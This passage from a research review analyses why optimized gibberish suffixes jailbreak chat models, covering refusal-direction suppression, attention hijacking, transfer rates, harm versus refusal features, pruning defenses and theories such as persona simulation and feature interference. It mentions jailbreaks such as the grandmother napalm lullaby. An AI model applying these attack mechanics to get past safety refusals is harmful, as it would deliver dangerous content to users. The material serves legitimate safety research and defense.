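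| Model | Success with the direction removed | Success with a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.6% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 6.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B Chat | 84.3% | 83.5% |

Suffixes and removing the single direction succeeded at nearly equal rates on the Qwen models, but suffixes succeeded more often on every Llama-2 model, and eight times as often on the largest. Llama-2's system prompt contains safety instructions, and without that prompt, removing the direction succeeded 61% to 80% of the time. The direction may therefore capture only part of what makes Llama-2 refuse when the prompt is present, and suffixes can evidently overcome some of the rest.

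### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the shift of attention on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes for the 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, optimizing each on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

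They first located the part of the computation that the attacks depend on. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention to the suffix from one later stretch of text at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked it from the template tokens just before the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it from the tokens of the reply.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the suffix matters at the template tokens only because it produces an affirmative opening there. They supplied the opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, this still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. A suffix therefore leaves something in the template tokens that continues to favor compliance after the opening. This helps explain why the model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings resisted supplied openings better than it resisted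 suffixes.

In the reverse test, the researchers copied the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that an attention layer's output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. For any part of the prompt,

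dominance = (contribution of the part · total output) / |total output|²

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. Suppose the total output is (10, 0), and the suffix contributes (8, 3), the request (1, −2) and the template (1, −1). The suffix then has a dominance of 0.8, and the other two have 0.1 each. When one part has a much higher score than the rest, the researchers say it hijacks the context.

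Optimized suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other suffixes compared, which included random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions and readable jailbreaks. In one example, the request's contribution faded from about the seventh layer, and the suffix supplied most of the output after the fifteenth.

The suffixes that worked on more requests also hijacked more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance peaked at 0.55 in one layer (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). Dominance in that layer accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranking. The trend also held among attempts that the model refused, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of the model complying.

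They then tested a defense. They found the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens that had the highest attention scores, and cut them to a tenth of their size. This can be done without knowing whether the message contains a suffix or where it is. The table gives the success rate of a set of suffix attacks, and scores on AlpacaEval, which rates replies to everyday instructions, and MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.

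| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, while ordinary performance fell by at most about two points. The attacks evidently depend on a concentration of attention that matters little for everyday requests. However, the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, and a new search on a defended model might find suffixes that avoid the defense.

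Hijacking in the later layers cannot explain every gibberish attack. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes attacks that put the gibberish before the request. In these attacks, later layers attend to the gibberish less and earlier layers attend to it more.

### Which suffixes work on new requests

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied how well measurements inside a model predict whether a suffix attack succeeds. For each of four chat models, the researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 attempts per model. A judge model scored the replies. In a separate check, it agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time.

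They measured three things for each attempt: how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix reduces that activation, and how far it moves the activations in all other directions. They call the reduction the suffix push:

push = (activation without suffix · r) − (activation with suffix · r)

In a regression with all three measurements, a larger push predicted more success on every model. With the other measurements at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 37 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 31 on Vicuna-13B, 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own activation of the refusal direction was a stronger one.

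The next table shows how much of the variation in attack success the regression explains. The last column also counts unexplained differences between individual requests and suffixes. For example, a request may be easy to attack for a reason the researchers did not measure.

| Model | Explained by the three measurements | With individual differences added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 69% | 84% |
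| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 59% | 83% |
| Vicuna-13B | 50% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 66% |

The measurements explain half or more of the variation on three models but less than a fifth on Llama-3.2-1B, so something other than the refusal direction must matter a good deal on that model. The similarity between a new request and the one used in the search explains at most 4.8% of the variation on any model. If a suffix depended on the topic of its original request, it should have worked better on similar requests, so this result supports the view that suffixes weaken refusal in general.

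Movement in the other directions could indicate that suffixes cause widespread disruption. Considered alone, more of this movement was associated with more success on all four models. After Ball and colleagues accounted for the push, more movement was associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2, and its effect was small compared with the strongest predictors. So general disruption does not seem to be what makes a suffix succeed. But the judge counted only harmful answers as successes, and a suffix that disrupted the model so badly that it wrote nonsense would have counted as a failure. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often suffixes do this.

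Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. The three measurements explained 35% of the variation in success when suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. They explained 4% in the other direction, with no significant effects, probably because so few of those attacks succeeded.

### Separate features for harm and refusal

A single direction may combine several things. To separate them, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They searched for features that affect refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated features that mattered for every type of harmful request as refusal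 features, and those that mattered only for certain types, such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

The harm features appear to drive the refusal features. When the researchers forced the harm features to negative values, the activity of the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. A much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%.

They then added suffixes to harmful requests. The full suffix reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the drop occurred at a word that presented the request as fiction. Also suppressing the harm features after that word had little further effect, so the word and the suppression may have acted on the same link between harm and refusal.

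However, the 72% and 35% are for a different kind of attack, which uses readable phrases that present a request as fiction or satire. Yeo and colleagues used these phrases because the gibberish suffixes they tried first did not work on either model. The problem was probably how they searched for suffixes, since Ben-Tov and colleagues found gibberish suffixes that work on chat versions of the same two models.

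Their results on disguised requests support the idea that a model can recognize harm without refusing. They compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the model refused, with misleadingly worded versions, which it answered. In Llama, the disguise reduced the refusal features by 40% and the harm features by only 10%. In Gemma, the figures were 73% and 49%, so there the disguise also hid much of the harm. The same two measurements would be useful for gibberish suffixes. If a suffix suppressed the refusal features but left the harm features active, the model would have understood the request and failed to refuse it. If both fell together, the suffix might have kept the model from registering the request at all.

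*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) made broader measurements, using directions for 1,036 concepts related to safety and alignment. Gibberish suffixes shifted some of these directions, and pushing the activations back reduced harmful output without making the models refuse more harmless requests. This suggests that the refusal direction is one of several safety-related signals that a suffix changes.

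### Weights that harmful answers depend on

The measurements so far concern how a suffix gets past refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied what produces the answer afterward. They multiplied each of a model's weights by the gradient of the log loss on harmful answers, to estimate how much less likely those answers would become if the weight were zero. They then set the weights with the highest estimates to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

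Removing the selected weights, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model), left general abilities fairly intact, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers, so the choice of weights mattered.

Orgad and colleagues tested a suffix attack on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B by optimizing one suffix on 25 harmful requests and trying it on others. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how willingly and specifically it answered the request. The average score was 0.281 on the original model and 0.002 on the pruned one.

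Pruning the same few weights also reduced harmful answers under several other kinds of jailbreak, so the model seems to produce its answer to a gibberish prompt in its usual way. We would expect this if the suffix removed an obstacle and left the predictor working. If the suffix had put the whole network into an abnormal state, we would have less reason to expect its output to depend on those weights.

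Part of the drop may occur because stronger refusals block the suffix. The pruned models refused more readily, and returned to refusing even after the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer. For supplied openings, Orgad and colleagues showed that stronger refusals were not the full explanation. When they also disabled refusal, the pruned models often wrote incoherent text instead of harmful answers. They did not report this test for suffixes. They also say that the weights their method identifies are necessary for harmful answers but are only part of what produces them.

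The attack had a different result on Qwen2.5 chat models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the suffixes, both models replied without refusing, but on unrelated topics such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. The average harmfulness scores were 0.049 and 0.026, even on the requests used in the search.

If a suffix had only switched off refusal, Qwen should have answered the harmful request. Instead, the request had little or no influence on the reply. The suffix may have taken so much attention that the model processed too little of the request, which would be a fault in how it processes text. Or the suffix may have contained words that suggested the new topic, and Qwen reasonably followed them. In either case, refusal training need not have failed, because fitness tips are harmless.

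### A suppressed refusal or an unread request

Most of these measurements are consistent with a failure of refusal. Optimized suffixes suppress the refusal direction, the size of the reduction predicts which attacks succeed, and the answers depend on weights that the model also uses under other attacks. But almost any successful jailbreak should coincide with a weak refusal signal, whatever weakened it, so a low reading on the refusal direction doesn't explain why the model fails to refuse.

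The attention results suggest a cause earlier in the computation. The template tokens collect information about the user's message before the reply begins. If nearly all of that information comes from the suffix, too little about the harmful request reaches them to trigger refusal, and activation along the refusal direction stays low. Refusal could then be working as intended on the information it receives. The fault would be that one stretch of text can keep information about another from reaching these tokens, which could also happen in a network with no refusal training. For example, a garbled string might make a model ignore an article it was supposed to summarize.

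On this account, the suffix crowds out the request, yet the model still answers the request when the attack succeeds. One explanation is that the crowding out is temporary. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's dominance at the last token before the reply, and each token of the reply can draw on the request again. The affirmative openings that the search targets also restate the request. By the time the request regains its influence, the reply has begun to comply, and refusal training has much less effect at that point. The Qwen models may show what happens when the request does not regain its influence. Nobody has directly tested whether the request loses and then regains influence in this way.

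Training after pretraining also shapes attention. Chat training gives the template tokens their role, and refusal training may have taught certain heads to check the request for harm. Arditi and colleagues examined only the eight heads most involved in refusal, so their result could reflect a weakness only in those heads. Ben-Tov and colleagues added up the contributions of all the heads, which makes a general weakness more plausible. A model would presumably also attend closely to a suffix that works as a garbled instruction, although the readable instructions in their comparison had much lower dominance.

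### The missing test on base models

The suffix measurements come from chat models, so they cannot show whether the hijacking existed before refusal training. Results from a chat model may not carry over to its base model, because later training reorganizes the network. Orgad and colleagues pruned the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, limiting the loss of accuracy on trivia questions to five points. Pruning reduced harmful answers to supplied openings by 92.2% in the chat version but by only 47.5% in the base version.

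The most direct test would repeat the dominance measurements on a base model and the chat model made from it. Researchers would give both models the same conversations as plain text and measure how much the suffix and the request each contribute at the last token before the reply. Dominance suits this comparison better than the refusal direction does, because Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from base models mostly fail to control refusal in the matching chat models.

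Researchers would need to search for suffixes separately on each model, with the same harmless target sentences, and to test random strings as a control. Ordinary documents that change subject abruptly would show how much a base model normally ignores earlier text, since it makes sense to pay less attention to one article once another has begun.

If strings that force the base model to write harmless sentences dominate it much more than an ordinary change of subject does, pretraining alone can produce the fault, and refusal is only one of the things it disrupts. Strong dominance that appears only in the chat model must have been created or greatly enlarged by later training. In that case, repeating the measurements after instruction tuning and again after refusal training would show which stage was responsible.

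## Arguments about what the suffix corrupts

A weakened refusal signal fits several accounts of what has gone wrong. The network may be predicting the Assistant badly, accurately predicting some other character, or applying a narrower refusal rule than its developers intended. Most of the published arguments for these views concern jailbreaks in general, and not all of them apply to gibberish.

### The intoxicated author

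*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a chat model to an author writing a character. During pretraining, the network learns to simulate many personas, because predicting a speech or a forum thread requires some model of the people writing it. Later training refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why fine-tuning a model to slip security holes into code can also lead it to express a wish to harm people, because a person who slips in such holes is more likely than others to express that wish.

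Optimized suffixes look like evidence against the theory that a model answers by predicting what the Assistant would say. Under this theory, a suffix should make the model comply only if the model represents the Assistant as more willing to help people whose requests contain that gibberish, and Marks and colleagues doubt that it does. They suggest that the suffix exploits bugs in the network, which still simulates the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to a story written by a drunk author, in which a character acts differently although the author never decided to change the character.

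The bug only has to affect the start of the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives the Assistant a 1 in 1,000 chance of complying with some request. An agreeable opening has a probability of 0.9 if the Assistant is complying and 0.0001 if it is refusing. Once the reply contains that opening, the probability that the Assistant is complying becomes

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.9

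The network then continues the text as it would for any character who has just agreed to help. This fits the finding that chat models and their base models make similar predictions after the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

Under the theory, the fault lies in the predictor, because an accurate predictor of the Assistant would refuse. But a chat model's predictor is shaped by both pretraining and refusal training, and the fault could come from either. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found internal features specific to models with later training. These features often concern refusal, and in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. If the suffix disrupts them, the predictor fails only because of something that refusal training added.

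Intoxication also suggests a general loss of ability, which researchers can measure. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines a jailbreak's cost as the share of a model's usefulness that disappears when the jailbreak succeeds:

tax = (accuracy of the unrestricted model − accuracy after the jailbreak) / accuracy of the unrestricted model

A model that solves 80% of a set of math problems without restrictions, but 60% after a jailbreak, has lost a quarter of its accuracy, which is a jailbreak tax of 25%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the tax shrinks as models become more capable, with almost none for Opus 4.6 under nearly all the attacks. The study did not examine gibberish suffixes separately. If optimized suffixes gave the same result, they would be impairing refusal specifically, whereas drunkenness impairs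 an author's writing in general.

### What could count against a bug

Anyone can blame a bug for output unlike anything a human would write, so the theory needs a test that could count against it. Marks and colleagues give one using a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right answer, or may be using the numbers to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would count against the theory, because the text would then have a purpose other than portraying the character.

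One theory treats suffix attacks as a case of an author who cannot do better. Neither a single odd reply nor what the model writes next can confirm this, because the theory is compatible with either continuation. If the model goes on complying, the explanation is that the network has inferred a compliant Assistant. If it takes the words back, as Vicuna did when it wrote an insult and then said it was kidding, the explanation is that the Assistant has returned.

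Patterns across many attacks would be more informative. If a suffix exploits a bug, its effects should help produce the attacker's target text but otherwise serve no consistent purpose. A bug would therefore be a poor explanation if hundreds of unrelated strings, each optimized for a different target, made a model work toward the same unfamiliar goal.

Marks and colleagues count systematic evidence of this kind, when it comes from readable text, against the extreme view that a chat model is still purely a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between a math problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the math problem and 1% to the other. Over 50 versions of the experiment, the chat model generally favored the task it preferred, while its base model typically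 split the two outcomes about evenly. The coin toss was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not writing.

If the analogy holds, other characters should be vulnerable too, since a drunk author would write the whole cast badly. To test this, researchers could give a chat model a play in which a librarian refuses to lend a rare book, and search for strings that make the librarian give in. They would run the same search on the Assistant with an equally harmless refusal, then repeat both searches on the base model. If the librarian gave in as easily as the Assistant, the fault would lie in how the network simulates characters generally. If only the Assistant gave in, and only in the chat model, the fault would more likely come from later training.

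### A change of character

One reader of the theory proposed that the suffix might instead change how the network portrays the Assistant character. To the network, the tokens might mean something like "the Assistant gives in to its wish to please". The network could then be working properly and making a reasonable inference from text that people cannot read.

The theory already allows for cases in which the model stops acting as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was asked to repeat one word many times and eventually produced text resembling its training data. In another case, the user's whole message was a programming template placeholder, and Claude Opus 4.5 replied with a long piece of code, which is a sensible continuation if the placeholder came from a script. Marks and colleagues do not apply this explanation to optimized suffixes, although many of the strings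 that Geiping and colleagues found also resembled code.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide a way to check whether the character has changed. They had three chat models answer the same 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, recorded the activations, and calculated

axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation over the other roles

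Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant's end, while roles such as ghost and bard lie near the opposite end. Pushing the models' activations away from the Assistant's end made the models more likely to take on another identity. Keeping the activations within a normal range made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a persona.

Researchers could take the same measurement after a successful gibberish attack. A shift toward the far end would suggest that the model is simulating a different character, while a normal value would suggest that it is simulating the Assistant badly. Harmful content might itself shift the activations, so researchers should also measure harmful replies to the same requests, obtained by supplying an affirmative opening for the model's reply.

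However, the axis would miss the change that the reader had in mind, because an Assistant that is merely too eager to please is still an Assistant and might stay near the same end of the axis. Detecting that change would require directions for individual traits. Lu and colleagues also calculated 240 of these, and research that Marks and colleagues cite found one for sycophancy. Behavior could also help detect the change, since a more compliant character should give in more easily on harmless matters too, such as agreeing that a wrong sum is right.

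Poor transfer between models is evidence against this explanation for at least some suffixes. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction separating characters ordered the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. A string that conveyed a character by its meaning should therefore often work on several models, but many suffixes fail even on a larger model from the same family. It is also hard to think of a character who would answer nonsense with one particular random number.

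### Features that never met in training

Another suggestion is that suffixes exploit interference between a network's internal features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over the other active features i

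The sum is the interference, which stays small on ordinary text because few features are active at once and because training tends to separate features that often appear together. Features that never appear together can overlap without raising the loss.

Suppose a harmful request activates a refusal feature at strength 1, and twenty unrelated features each overlap with it by −0.05. Ordinary text might activate two of them at full strength, which lowers the refusal feature's activation to 0.9. A string that activates all twenty at full strength lowers it to zero. The twenty features need not have anything to do with refusal, so the string would look like nonsense.

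Experiments on small networks support the mechanism. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used the overlaps between a small network's features to predict how the best attack would change its input. Attacks found by search closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

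The same mechanism occurs in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that the last stage of one such network had an average of about 126 active features for normal images and 351 for images altered by a strong attack. But none of these studies tested a language model. Image attacks also differ from suffix attacks because they make small changes to an existing picture, while a suffix adds new tokens.

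Ball and colleagues found in measurements on chat models that movement in directions other than refusal mattered little apart from the drop in the refusal signal. Interference would produce this pattern, because the unrelated features would matter only through their overlap with refusal. But any suffix with a strong effect on the network might also produce it.

Low transfer of attacks between models is weak evidence for either side. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between small networks 5% of the time when the training data left the arrangement of features to chance, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the same arrangement. Interference between overlapping features can therefore explain almost any transfer rate unless researchers measure the overlaps first.

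A direct test on a language model would use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that an optimized suffix activates. The overlaps between these features and the refusal direction should add up to the observed drop in the refusal signal, and the features should rarely occur together in the training text. Random strings of equally rare tokens might also activate many features, but their overlaps with the refusal direction should mostly cancel out.

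Replacing tokens in a suffix could help distinguish whether it works by interfering with refusal or by changing the character the model plays. If the suffix changes the character through its meaning, replacing a token with a related word should often preserve the effect. An unrelated token should work just as well if the cause is interference and the new token's features overlap with refusal to the same degree. The two explanations can also combine, since a string might accidentally activate another character's features.

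Interference between features would be a specific cause of the author's intoxication. It also explains more than failures of refusal, because interference can also affect the features behind a Wikipedia sentence or a random number. Pretraining probably creates most of the overlaps between features. But refusal training may strengthen a refusal feature using a fairly narrow set of prompts, which puts little pressure on the network to keep that feature separate from everything else it represents.

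### The wrong rule

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* attributes jailbreaks to what models learn from refusal training. The post disputes the view that capable models will readily adopt human values because their training text is full of them. It argues that "don't help people cause serious harm" should be among the easiest values to learn. Developers have trained models on it for years and have strong commercial reasons to succeed, yet people jailbreak new models within days. The post argues that models learned narrower rules instead, which it calls "proxies".

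According to a footnote, this may be more than a lack of robustness to attack, because the models seem to know the rule and break it anyway. A stricter version of the argument is that a system never internalized a value if any text can make it act against that value. That standard is too high to be useful, because drugs or an elaborate deception can make a decent person do harm.

A commenter on the post replies that values belong to characters, not to the network that simulates them. A prompt that tells the model to play an unrestricted AI introduces a new character and leaves the Assistant's values unchanged. On this view, asking whether the network itself is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The post's author answers that the whole system needs to be safe, so developers also need the Assistant to stay in control under attack.

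Other commenters distinguish being fooled from having bad values. In one well-known jailbreak, the user claims that their late grandmother used to sing a napalm recipe as a lullaby. If that were true, repeating the recipe would do little further harm, so an assistant that complied would be gullible but not malicious. An opponent objects that most jailbreaks don't work by giving the model a false belief that would justify complying.

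Readable jailbreaks differ in whether they suppress a model's harmfulness signal, its refusal signal, or both. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in two chat models. Before the reply began, a jailbreak that assigned a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, one that reworded the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and one that disguised the request as code suppressed both. The harmfulness signal returned while the models were writing their answers, although more weakly for the requests disguised as code. So some attacks hide the harm at first, but the models keep writing after the signal returns. An active harmfulness signal doesn't prove that a model believes the request is harmful, but it makes "the model was fooled" an incomplete explanation of the whole reply.

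Chua and colleagues left out attacks that use gradients to search for a string, which is how most gibberish suffixes are found. Their method could test the idea that a suffix temporarily crowds out the request. If it does, the harmfulness signal should be weak just before the model replies and return as the model restates the request at the start of its reply.

Each of these arguments is weaker when applied to gibberish. A lullaby gives the Assistant a false reason to comply, but no one can identify such a reason in a jumble of tokens. At most, the suffix might stop the network from registering the request, which is closer to not hearing a question than to being deceived about it. The reply about characters is also weaker, because a suffix usually doesn't name the character the Assistant should play, as a readable jailbreak may. Independent evidence is therefore needed to show that the character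 has changed.

The proxy argument applies better, but only to part of the evidence. It explains why an added space can remove refusals, since a rule learned in one format may not extend to another. It is harder to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' finding that random suffixes left the refusal signal strong, because a rule that survives most random suffixes but fails after one selected string is not obviously narrow. It also doesn't explain why Cherepanova and Zou could force models to write sentences about worms and footballers, since no rule about harm forbids them.

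Refusals can also extend further than the proxy argument suggests. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, with no user or conversation. The model always changed the subject. Its training had mostly concerned the Assistant's replies, but this behavior carried over to plain documents.

However, the division between readable and unreadable attacks is not sharp. A commenter on the jailbreaking post points out that rewording a tuned readable jailbreak often makes it much less effective, so its story is only part of why it works. The commenter also notes that gibberish attacks contain almost no understandable tactics, apart from an occasional loaded word. Readable jailbreaks may therefore exploit some of the same accidents of wording as suffixes, which would make them weaker evidence about what rule a model has learned.

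### Consequences for the imitation bounds

None of these interpretations gives much reason to doubt the capability bound, since the outputs are usually text that people could write. A suffix can give a user access to abilities that refusals blocked, but any superhuman ability among them would have come from training.

| Interpretation | Capability bound | Range bound | Context-by-context bound |
|---|---|---|---|
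| The network simulates the Assistant badly | Not threatened | Threatened only if the output breaks down into text nobody would write | The chat model violates it; the base model does too if the fault comes from pretraining |
| The string indicates a different character | Not threatened | Not threatened | The base model can satisfy it; the chat model departs from the Assistant |
| Features interfere | Not threatened | More exposed, since unusual combinations of features could produce unhuman text | Violated wherever the interference changes the prediction |
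| The model learned too narrow a rule for refusing | Not threatened | Not threatened | The base model can satisfy it; the chat model departs from the Assistant |
| The model is fooled, or does not register the request | Not threatened | Not threatened | Violated unless the person it should imitate would make the same mistake |

Llama-2's runaway replies of several thousand tokens are the clearest challenge to the range bound. They may not breach it, though, because people also produce pages of nonsense when they lean on a keyboard or run a faulty program. An attacker who wants a useful answer also has a reason to avoid such replies.

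The context-by-context bound is harder to apply to a chat model than to a base model because the Assistant is partly a developer's invention, whereas the writers of the pretraining text were real people, even though nobody recorded how they would continue an optimized string. Marks and colleagues note that some traits developers may want in the Assistant, such as comfort with being turned off or modified, are unusual in both people and fictional characters. To measure how far a suffix moves a chat model from the Assistant, researchers would have to decide how the Assistant should answer a message that ends in nonsense. It could reasonably refuse the request or ask what the nonsense means, so the standard would have to be a range of replies.
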